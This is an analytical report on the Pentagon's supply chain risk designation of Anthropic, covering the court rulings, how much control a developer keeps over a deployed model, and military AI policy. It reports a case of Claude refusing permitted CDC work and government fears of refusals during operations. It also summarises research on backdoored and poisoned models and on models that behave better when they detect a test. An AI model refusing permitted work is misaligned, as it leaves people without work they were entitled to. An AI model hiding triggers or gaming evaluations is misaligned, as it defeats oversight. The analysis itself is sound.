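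The majority also had to find that the manipulation posed a danger to national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after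 delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply new versions.

The majority treats Anthropic's training of Claude as the manipulation, and the contract terms as evidence of what Anthropic might train Claude to refuse. Lin had described the same usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The majority therefore relies on a link between the contract and the model that Lin did not find in her record. Under the majority's test, a vendor that restricted use by contract but had no influence over how its product behaved would have a stronger argument than Anthropic did.

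CCIA reports that the majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" on questions that involve national security assessments. That deference helped the government most on the question of whether Claude's restrictions were dangerous. But the majority defined "manipulate" by interpreting the statute itself, so its definition would also apply to other suppliers, even where the security argument is much weaker.

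### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson wrote only about the definition. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, considered the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". In her view, Section 4713 covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (as quoted by CCIA). An American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product does not fit that description.

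She also objected to the consequences of the majority's interpretation. Under what she called the secretary's "sterilized" definition, a contractor becomes a certain source of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Such a contractor would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", she wrote, according to MeriTalk. She did not accept that Congress intended this.

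According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page, Henderson argued in dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition. The passages that CCIA and MeriTalk quote contradict this, so the summary is wrong and has probably left out the word "not".

Her interpretation also has a difficulty. If deception is essential, Section 4713 would not cover a supplier that openly threatened to shut down a weapons system during a war unless the government changed an unrelated policy. Most people would call that a serious supply chain risk, but the Pentagon would have to rely on contract law or other powers. A court could avoid this result by requiring hostility without requiring deception. That would still exclude Anthropic's restrictions, and it fits the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", since people can sabotage things openly.

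### Five test cases

The table below applies each interpretation to five suppliers. The courts have considered only the one whose model is trained to refuse requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the logistics firm and the unpaid cloud bill as open questions after the D.C. Circuit's decision. The answers in the table are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| Supplier | Section 3252, Lin | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, Henderson |
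|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign software maker under state orders | Yes, for a national security system | Yes | Yes, if the orders could involve covert interference |
| Logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone | No | Arguable | No |
| Cloud provider that suspends service over unpaid bills | No | Probably meets the definition | No |
| AI model openly trained to refuse some requests | No | Yes | No |
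| Vendor that declines to renew its contract | No | Probably not | No |

All three interpretations cover a foreign software maker that a hostile government could order to insert a back door. The company's intentions matter little, even under Section 3252, because the state giving the orders can be the adversary. The answer is less certain if the orders are public, such as when a foreign law forbids the company to serve the US military. The majority would still find a person able to deny the use of the product. Lin would find an adversary but no covert act, and Henderson would find no deception.

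**The logistics firm.** A firm that refuses to put its drivers in danger is openly protecting its staff, so neither Lin nor Henderson would count it as a risk. Under the majority's interpretation, the firm's motive is irrelevant and the outcome depends on what it supplies. Section 4713 covers information technology and services that contain it, but not transport as such, so a firm that provides only trucks and drivers should fall outside the law. If the firm also runs the software that tracks military cargo, an agency could argue that the firm controls the operation of a covered service and is refusing to provide that service. This argument looks strained if the firm withholds its drivers but leaves the software running. It would be stronger if the firm switched off the software for the war zone.

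A cloud provider that suspends an agency's account over an unpaid bill shows most clearly how broad the majority's definition is. Section 4713 expressly covers cloud services. A provider controls how its service operates, and suspending an account denies the customer use of the service. If motive does not matter, the provider meets the definition even if it has a good commercial reason for the suspension. The risk would arguably exist from the day the provider signed a contract with a suspension clause, because from then on it would be willing and able to cut the customer off. The separate requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available should protect the provider, since the agency could pay the bill. Lin and Henderson would not need to reach that requirement, because an open suspension for non-payment is neither subversive nor deceptive.

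**The model trained to refuse requests.** On the majority's reasoning, any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests manipulates it. This would apply to refusals beyond surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, although the Pentagon would find it much harder to show that such a refusal threatened national security. Lin and Henderson find it decisive that Anthropic disclosed its restrictions. Both would presumably decide differently if a developer secretly trained a model to give bad answers to military users, because that would be a malicious function of the kind both statutes name.

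**The vendor that does not renew.** A company that performs its contract in full and then declines to sell again does deny the government something, but it has not changed how its product works, and the statute also requires an act on the product. A supplier that cut off a system in the middle of its contract, or trained it to stop working on the expiry date, would have a weaker argument that the statute does not cover it. Even Thayer (2026), a firm supporter of the Pentagon, writes that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement criticizing Lin's decision. Anthropic's position is closer to that of a vendor that does not renew than the government's description of a company seeking a veto suggests, because Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

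### Reliability, motive and the limits on the power

The government's case is strongest from the point of view of the person using the system. If software that supports an air defense crew refuses a request during an attack, the crew is in the same danger whether a foreign agent planted the refusal or a safety team trained it. The agency responsible for the crew has to ask whether the software will work, whatever the supplier's intentions. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. At the hearing in May, Katsas made a similar point about Claude, saying "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government.

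Motive does matter to the user in one respect, because it affects how well the agency can prepare. A saboteur hides the flaw and chooses the worst moment to use it, whereas an agency that is told of a restriction can test for it, keep the model away from the affected tasks or buy another product. Training is imprecise, so a model may also refuse things its developer never meant to forbid, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government can point to that risk, but other AI models share it, and the government conceded before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability alone therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors. The reason has to be the two restrictions or the Pentagon's distrust of the company.

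Critics of the majority object mainly that its definition would cover too many companies. All software vendors decide how their products operate, and most products restrict use in some way. A login screen denies access to people without a password, and a software license may limit the number of users. Taken literally, the majority's definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" cover both. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read the ruling more narrowly, as covering limits on functions that the government believes are operationally necessary. That reading would exclude the login screen, which the government wants. But it would also make the definition depend on what the agency believes it needs, so a supplier could become a risk because its customer's requirements changed.

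Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling would discourage safeguards. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The officials include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority treated Anthropic's manipulation as certain partly because the company said what it would refuse, so developers might also conclude that it is safer to leave their restrictions vague.

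The legal commentaries on the opinion report no limit that the majority placed on the word "manipulate". The remaining limits are the statute's other conditions for an exclusion, such as necessity and the lack of a milder measure. Together, these should protect sellers of ordinary software in ordinary circumstances. Because of them, meeting the definition does not automatically lead to exclusion, which some critics overlook.

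It is less clear how much these limits would protect a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. Each depends largely on the agency's own judgment about security, which the majority reviewed with deference. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument that the Pentagon had other reasonable options. According to Stanciuc, Katsas also wrote that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the secretary. A future court could still distinguish Anthropic's case by requiring evidence that a product had actually failed government users, or that the system at stake was critical. The majority relied on facts of both kinds but does not appear to have said that either was essential.

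### The arguments over rehearing

Anthropic's rehearing petition of 13 October deliberately starts by attacking the definition. Anthropic argues that the majority took a law aimed at hostile foreign actors and turned it into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. By saying "presumptively", Anthropic concedes that other parts of the statute may still protect a contractor that meets the definition. The petition is weaker where it suggests that the law is only about foreign threats, because Congress wrote "any person" and Henderson's own interpretation depends on subversion and deception. Anthropic needs to show that "manipulate" means something worse than designing a product openly, not that the law covers only foreigners.

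According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), the company also warns that the decision would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This is close to Henderson's point about the choice a contractor would face. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. A dictionary can show that "manipulate" has a neutral meaning, but not which meaning Congress intended. Legislative history is also an imperfect guide, because the words of a statute may cover threats that lawmakers didn't discuss.

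The panel's definition of "manipulate" governs every agency and supplier, so its meaning is a broad legal question even if Anthropic's circumstances are rare. The government's position, as reported by Foretek, is that the full court has no broad legal question to settle. There is a reasonable argument for that position. Few suppliers have trained a product to refuse tasks, argued with the Pentagon over those refusals and then declined to change the terms, so the panel may simply have applied ordinary words to unusual facts.

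### How far the rulings conflict

The two decisions are compatible on the definitions, and the majority said so itself, according to RedState. It reasoned that "adversary" in Section 3252 implies malicious or subversive conduct, while Section 4713 applies to "any person" and does not require a bad motive. That comes close to agreeing with Lin about Section 3252, the statute in her case. The courts' factual conclusions also conflict less than they appear to, because Lin found no reason to suspect covert sabotage, while the majority found ample support for a different worry, that Claude would refuse to do what the Pentagon wanted.

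They differ more in how they interpret a list. Lin took the specific words in Section 3252 as a sign that Congress was concerned with covert wrongdoing, and both "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" also appear in Section 4713. If she had interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in the same way, she might have reached Henderson's conclusion. But she also relied on "adversary", which Section 4713 lacks, so her decision does not show how she would have ruled under Section 4713. The two courts do contradict each other on whether the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, a constitutional question that does not depend on either definition.

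Lin's interpretation gives other suppliers little protection, because an agency that wants to exclude a company over an openly stated restriction can use Section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit interprets as not requiring an enemy to be involved. The Pentagon would have reason to prefer Section 3252 mainly when it suspects real subversion and wants to act without giving the supplier notice or reasons.

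## How much control a developer keeps over a delivered model

The courts also had to consider what Anthropic could do to Claude once the Pentagon had it. The Michael memo claimed that Anthropic could switch off or alter the model in the middle of a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it loses contact with the model on delivery, and the government did not rebut it. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that a company can train its own preferences into a model before delivery, which is true of every developer.

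### Four ways to influence a model

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to a prompt. Anthropic uses part of Claude's training to make it follow human values and intentions more reliably, which is called alignment. A model can also learn at this stage to refuse certain requests. Whatever it learns is stored in the weights, so it reaches every customer. This training is imprecise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that models like Claude can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in the training data. This risk is greater when a model acts with little supervision.

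A developer can also run safeguards alongside the model to check its use in real time. On the commercial version of Claude, these safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a request or change what the model does.

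Remote access to a customer's system would let a developer read prompts, change the model or shut it down. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic has no such access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

Anthropic's remaining control is contractual, through a usage policy that binds the customer legally but has no effect on the software. Because Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, it would probably learn of a breach only from a partner, the press or the Pentagon itself. Anthropic could then complain, sue or decline to supply another model, but the installed copy would keep working.

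Training Claude to refuse a task stops an officer from using it for that task. If only the contract forbids the task, Claude may still do it, and a legal dispute could follow.

### From training to a classified network

Anthropic has the most control during training. It chooses the data and methods, can examine the model at every stage, and can change it or decide not to release it. The customer sees none of this unless Anthropic shares it.

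Anthropic then delivers the finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Lin's order describes this delivery as the company's whole role in putting Claude on the department's systems. Anthropic can still refuse to deliver the model at this point, but it does not install the model on classified networks.

Before anyone uses the model in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its behavior. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to feedback and requests, so it learns what the evaluators choose to tell it and can supply a revised model if they find a problem. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model.

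Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or turn it off. Claude does not learn from its work, so the weights stay the same. Its answers can still vary, because a language model may respond differently to the same question asked twice, and a contractor can change the documents or software tools it connects to the model. Anthropic does not control either source of variation. In its February statement, Anthropic said national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

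Anthropic regains some influence when the Pentagon wants a newer model, because Anthropic decides what to offer. It has to train a full replacement for the old model, since it cannot update Claude with a small patch, and the replacement goes through the same testing and approval. The Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. On 5 March, after the designation, Anthropic offered to keep providing models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to move to another supplier and the government allowed it.

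Most of this account comes from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Both have an interest in the outcome. However, the Pentagon runs the systems they described and could easily have contradicted them, but did not. The government's lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their argument.

### The Michael memo's technical claims

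Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might "disable its technology" in wartime if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic would do this. She also found no evidence of the alleged risks in the record's due diligence report on the company, which an outside vendor prepared before the designation.

The government's position changed during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March opposing Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he left this out and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

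Michael also wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. A backdoor can mean a hidden way into a system from outside, and the evidence that Anthropic has no remote access addresses that concern. But researchers also use the word for a hidden rule that a model has learned in training. Such a model would behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase, date or situation, and then do something harmful. This would require no connection to the developer and no change to the model's weights, so Anthropic's evidence that deployed models are static does not rule it out.

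There is no evidence that Claude contains one. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

The memo's third warning was about "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This could happen to a system that its developer keeps retraining while people use it, but a deployed copy of Claude cannot change on its own, and Anthropic cannot feed it new data. A static model does go out of date, however. If an enemy adopts new tactics, a model trained before then may give worse advice even though its weights are the same. The usual remedy is a newer model, so the Pentagon has to weigh the risk of keeping an outdated model against the risk that the next version will behave differently.

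Lin concluded that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if the department had asked. This is fair for the claims about drift and about shutting Claude off or changing it remotely. It is less convincing for hidden behavior, because a developer can't show that it is trustworthy just by giving assurances.

### The CDC refusals

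The government's best example of Claude failing a federal user is from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some staff prompts in 2025 because staff were using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Lin does not describe the refused prompts. A disease agency may well need to ask about dangerous pathogens in ways that would worry the developer of a public chatbot.

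The CDC's own staff could see the fault. Anthropic worked out the fix with the government and outside partners, and described the issue as "now almost resolved" in the emails between Amodei and Michael that winter.

James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, raised the incident at the hearing on 30 July, according to Parloff. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model. Harlow replied that a guardrail had still blocked a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same could happen when soldiers' and civilians' lives were at stake.

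He was right that the consequences could be much worse in combat. A scientist whose prompt fails can rephrase it or call for help, but a crew under attack may not have time. But the incident is weak evidence for the government's broader theory, because nobody had secretly changed the model. Anthropic had set restrictions for the general public, and a specialist agency ran into them. The Pentagon can avoid most such failures by choosing the right version and testing it on its own tasks, as it was already doing with Claude Gov.

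### Changes before delivery

The government's remaining argument is about what Anthropic could do before it hands over a new model. In its court papers, the government said Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter the model's behavior to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. The government called this "model poisoning".

In Parloff's account of the hearing, Harlow compared Claude with a rifle. An army can take a rifle apart and check that the manufacturer followed the specifications. It cannot inspect a frontier AI model this way, because the model is enormous and opaque and its developer has privileged access to it. The Pentagon also needs the latest models, so it cannot inspect one version and rely on it indefinitely. Each new version gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without telling the customer.

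Lin asked whether this was different from buying drones, since any new shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow said that AI differed even from traditional software because the Pentagon could not look inside it in the same way. An engineer can in principle find a self-destruct instruction by reading a drone's source code, but a refusal or a bias in a language model may be spread over a vast number of weights, none of which means much on its own.

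In March Michael described a less dramatic version of this risk. According to Semafor, he said that a model might have a "policy bias" that came from its developer's constitution, culture and people. By "constitution" he presumably meant the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training Claude. He had no objection to Boeing using such a model for commercial jets, but he did not want the defense contractor Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons for him. On this view, a biased answer from Claude could lead an engineer to design a worse weapon, even if Claude was not installed in it. Michael's worry is coherent, but engineers check and test a weapon's design whether or not an AI model helped with it, and he gave no example of Claude making a design worse.

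Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Lin that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon anything and then sabotage the model, rather than publicly insist on usage restrictions. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic was planning sabotage when it refused to sign. It does not fully answer the government's fear about later versions, since a company that gave in under pressure might be tempted to preserve its restrictions quietly through training. But if that was the Pentagon's fear, the contract it demanded would not have solved the problem, because no clause can show the customer what the developer has trained a model to do.

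On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic can only offer the Pentagon a new model. The Pentagon can refuse it, or keep the old one while it runs more tests, so a harmful change would have to get through those tests before it took effect. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to Anthropic's ability to "push updates", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, but "push" suggests that Anthropic can install updates without the Pentagon's approval.

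### How much testing can reveal

Lin was satisfied with the testing because the government produced no evidence that the tests would miss a vulnerability. The evaluators gave Claude the kinds of tasks the Pentagon planned to give it, so they would probably notice if it regularly refused to analyze satellite images or plan a cyber operation. They would have a much harder time finding a behavior that appeared only in a rare situation nobody had thought to test.

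Published research supports the government's concern better than the government's own record did. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models to have a hidden goal or a secret trigger and tested whether other people could detect it, with mixed results. Investigators do best when they can study the weights and training data as well as talk to the model. Those who can only ask it questions sometimes miss the problem completely. A military customer does not normally receive the developer's training data.

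Other experiments have shown that a small number of corrupted documents in the training data can be enough to plant a simple trigger. An outsider who got such documents into the data could therefore create a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. The Pentagon has reason to worry about backdoors even with a supplier it trusts completely.

Recent models can also sometimes recognize a test. A model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation will look safer in tests than it is in use. Evaluators can reduce the problem by making their tests more realistic, but they cannot easily prove that they have removed it. Researchers have made progress in reading a model's internal workings directly, which can help investigators find particular problems, but investigators cannot yet use these methods to certify that a frontier model has none.

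In most of these experiments, researchers planted the flaws themselves, often in models smaller than Claude. The experiments show that hidden behavior can survive testing, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in commercial models or whether any developer has deliberately put it there. The Pentagon's tests are good evidence that Claude Gov does the jobs the evaluators gave it, but weaker evidence that it would never do something unexpected in a war.

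### Is the risk peculiar to Anthropic?

At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government. The description applies equally to the models the Pentagon now uses instead. Every frontier developer trains its models where customers can't see and regularly replaces them, and none can fully explain why its models answer as they do. Mongan made this point to Judge Lin, and the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other black box.

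Replacing Claude with a competitor's model therefore does not remove the technical risk, because the Pentagon would still have to test the new model and would face the same difficulties. If the Pentagon were worried mainly about hidden behavior, it would make sense to apply stricter precautions to every supplier. For example, it could keep an approved older version available in case a new one failed, or have models from two companies check each other's work on important tasks.

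The government can reply that developers with the same ability to build refusals into a model may not be equally likely to do so. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it considered some lawful uses of Claude unacceptable, so the department might think it more likely than other developers to train those objections into a future model. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's models more closely, or to buy from someone else. But it is a judgment about the company's intentions, based largely on how Anthropic had behaved in the negotiations and the press. A developer that never mentions its objections could build the same refusals into its model, and the Pentagon would have less warning.

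### Hosted, government-run and open-weight models

Some of the Michael memo's warnings would have been reasonable if the Pentagon had been using a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. The customer sends prompts over a network and receives answers. The developer can normally block requests, suspend an account or replace the model, and it may be able to read the prompts if the contract and its privacy rules permit.

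The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. A government can run such a model on its own computers, keep it for as long as it likes and retrain it, for instance to remove refusals. The table compares the usual arrangements with Claude Gov.

| Developer's influence | Model hosted by the developer | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Open-weight model on government computers |
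|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior fixed in training | Strong | Strong | Strong at first, but the government can retrain the model |
| Real-time safeguards | Can monitor and block requests | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot block requests | None, unless the government adds its own |
| Remote access | Can change the model or shut it off | None | None |
| Contract terms | Can suspend service over a breach | Can object, sue or withhold new models | License terms, which are hard to enforce without seeing the use |
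| Replacement | Developer usually decides when to retire a version | Pentagon decides when to install a new version | Government decides, but depends on someone releasing a better model |

With open weights, the Pentagon could keep using a model after its supplier refused to continue, but the model could still have hidden behavior. The government could download every weight and still not know what they all do together. Retraining might remove a refusal that government engineers had noticed but leave a secret trigger in place, or it might introduce new mistakes. The government would also have to provide much of the engineering support that a commercial supplier normally includes. The most capable models are generally not available with open weights.

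Because the Pentagon runs Claude on its own systems, it already has most of the protection it needs against a sudden shutdown. Anthropic's main remaining power is to decide how to train the next model and whether to supply it. If Anthropic refuses to supply it, the Pentagon will feel the effect only gradually, as its existing copy falls behind newer systems.

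## Who sets the limits on military use of AI

The Pentagon had used Claude under the two restrictions since 2024, so by early 2026 it seems to have objected more to a supplier setting them than to what they prevented.

### The "all lawful uses" clause

Hegseth set the policy in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In the same paragraph, he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, so the policy covers how developers train a model as well as what their contracts prohibit.

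Under an ordinary usage policy, both the law and the supplier must permit a use. The clause removes the need for the supplier's permission, so the contract's limits change whenever the law does. Congress can narrow what the clause covers by prohibiting a use, and the Pentagon can widen it after the supplier has signed by relaxing one of its own rules.

The Pentagon itself sets many of the limits on military use of AI. Hegseth's memo orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The memo does not mention the department's rules on autonomous weapons, but most of those are not in statute.

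There is a good practical case for the clause. The Pentagon buys models from several developers, and contractors combine them in one product. If each developer had its own list of prohibited uses, an officer would have to know which model performed each function, and the product as a whole could do only what the strictest supplier allowed.

### Lethal autonomous warfare

Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the department did not accept the offer, according to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*.

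The law of armed conflict requires every military to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon it uses. No US statute generally prohibits weapons that choose their own targets. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last updated in 2023. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says this does not mean manual control. A person can assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

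The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who approve development. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of a waiver within 30 days and explain its reasons, but the Pentagon does not need their consent.

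The directive may soon change. On 19 May Michael told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and he expected the policy to change more often. The Pentagon had asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

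Michael's examples are a good argument against banning all autonomy in weapons. He described a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, which leaves little time for a person to approve the shot. But Anthropic's restriction is on *lethal* autonomous warfare, so it may not cover an interceptor whose target is a missile. It more clearly covers a drone that searches a town and decides which people to kill. Directive 3000.09 could allow such a drone if the officials approved it and a commander judged where and when to send it.

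### Mass surveillance of Americans

Besides the gap in the law that Amodei had pointed out, Anthropic had a technical worry about surveillance. It thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Several laws already restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and law enforcement. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333 and the procedures under it limit what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops in civilian law enforcement.

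These laws contain far fewer rules about information the government buys. Phone apps and advertisers collect people's locations and habits, and data brokers sell the results. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a suspect's past locations from a phone company. That case concerned records the government had compelled the company to hand over. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available location data. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it.

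A hypothetical case shows what the restriction adds to the law. Suppose a military counterintelligence office suspects that foreign agents are watching US bases. It buys a year of location records for two million phones that have passed near the bases. The records contain no names, so the office also buys address and shopping data. It then asks Claude to do the following:

1. Find where each phone spends the night and match that address to a name.
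2. Add the person's employer, purchases, public posts and regular contacts.
3. Write a profile of each person and rank all two million by how suspicious they look.

If a human analyst needed half an hour for each profile, the job would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. No office would assign that many people to it, so until recently the amount of labor required protected most Americans as much as the law did. A language model removes most of that labor.

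The project is at least arguably lawful. In the Defense Intelligence Agency's view, the purchase needs no warrant, and counterintelligence is an authorized purpose. The Pentagon's procedures would limit how long the office could keep the profiles and who it could share them with. A court might decide that the combined profiles amount to a search, but only if one of the two million people found out and sued. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the office could therefore proceed on its own lawyers' advice. Anthropic's restriction would forbid the project, because nearly everyone in the data would be an American not suspected of anything. It would presumably allow a narrower search, such as one for phones that had also visited a known foreign intelligence site. But "mass" has no exact threshold, so the two sides could easily disagree about a search of 5,000 people.

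The Pentagon has never claimed to need unlawful surveillance. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, writes that the Pentagon refuses to buy models whose built-in restrictions rule out lawful uses. OpenAI reported that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. If so, Anthropic's restriction on it would not have blocked any use the Pentagon considers lawful, unless the two sides meant different things by surveillance. The most likely difference is whether the term covers the use of purchased data.

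### The government's argument

The case for the clause has three premises:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to elected officials and the people they appoint, who answer to Congress, the courts and the voters.
2. The law already limits those decisions, and obeying it is the government's responsibility, not the supplier's.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of the decision for itself, which gives it a veto.

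If all three are true, a company that supplies the military should accept every lawful use.

**Elected officials answer for the use of force.** Few people on either side dispute this principle, and Amodei accepted it in public. But officials can answer only for what others know about. Much military and intelligence work is secret, so voters can't judge it and the people affected rarely learn enough to sue. The government can fairly reply that imperfect accountability is better than none, since nobody outside Anthropic votes on its usage policy and the company can change it whenever it likes.

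The law already sets limits on military use of AI, but the most specific ones for autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote, can waive and plans to revise. "Lawful" therefore partly means whatever the department currently allows itself to do. A defender of the clause would say that Congress knows about the directive and could replace it at any time, so leaving it in place is also a decision by elected representatives. That argument is reasonable for weapons, since Congress has asked for reports on the directive several times. It is weaker for surveillance, because Congress can't easily legislate about purchases and analysis that agencies keep secret.

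When a supplier refuses a military use of its AI, the government loses one tool but its decision stands, so the restriction is not a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", which suggests that he did not need Anthropic's consent to act. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies to put AI on its classified networks. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum in June ordered national security agencies to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

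The government has two better replies than the word "veto" suggests. The first is that the Pentagon could not replace Claude within hours if a restriction became a problem in the middle of an operation, since it allowed itself 180 days to remove the model. But Anthropic's restrictions were general and the Pentagon knew them in advance, so it could avoid relying on Claude for restricted tasks. The second is Michael's account of having to phone the company for exceptions. This is closer to a real veto, because Anthropic would be deciding about a particular operation while it was under way. Amodei has denied wanting that role, and Her Campus quotes him as saying the restrictions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

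The other reply is that developers may all refuse the same thing. OpenAI says several other frontier labs generally share its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If every leading developer refused to support a lawful use, the government would have to accept a weaker model, build its own or compel someone to supply one. The companies would together come close to holding a veto, even though no single company held one. Whether a refusal amounts to a veto therefore depends on what alternatives the government has and how quickly it can switch. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives in February 2026.

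Even if every premise of the argument is true, it follows only that the Pentagon may insist on its clause and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. Castro thinks neither side is inherently wrong to walk away from a sale, but argues that supply chain powers are not meant to force a company to accept terms it has rejected.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises:

1. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows where the model fails.
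2. The law has fallen behind what AI makes possible.
3. A company may decline to sell its product for uses that it considers wrong or unsafe.

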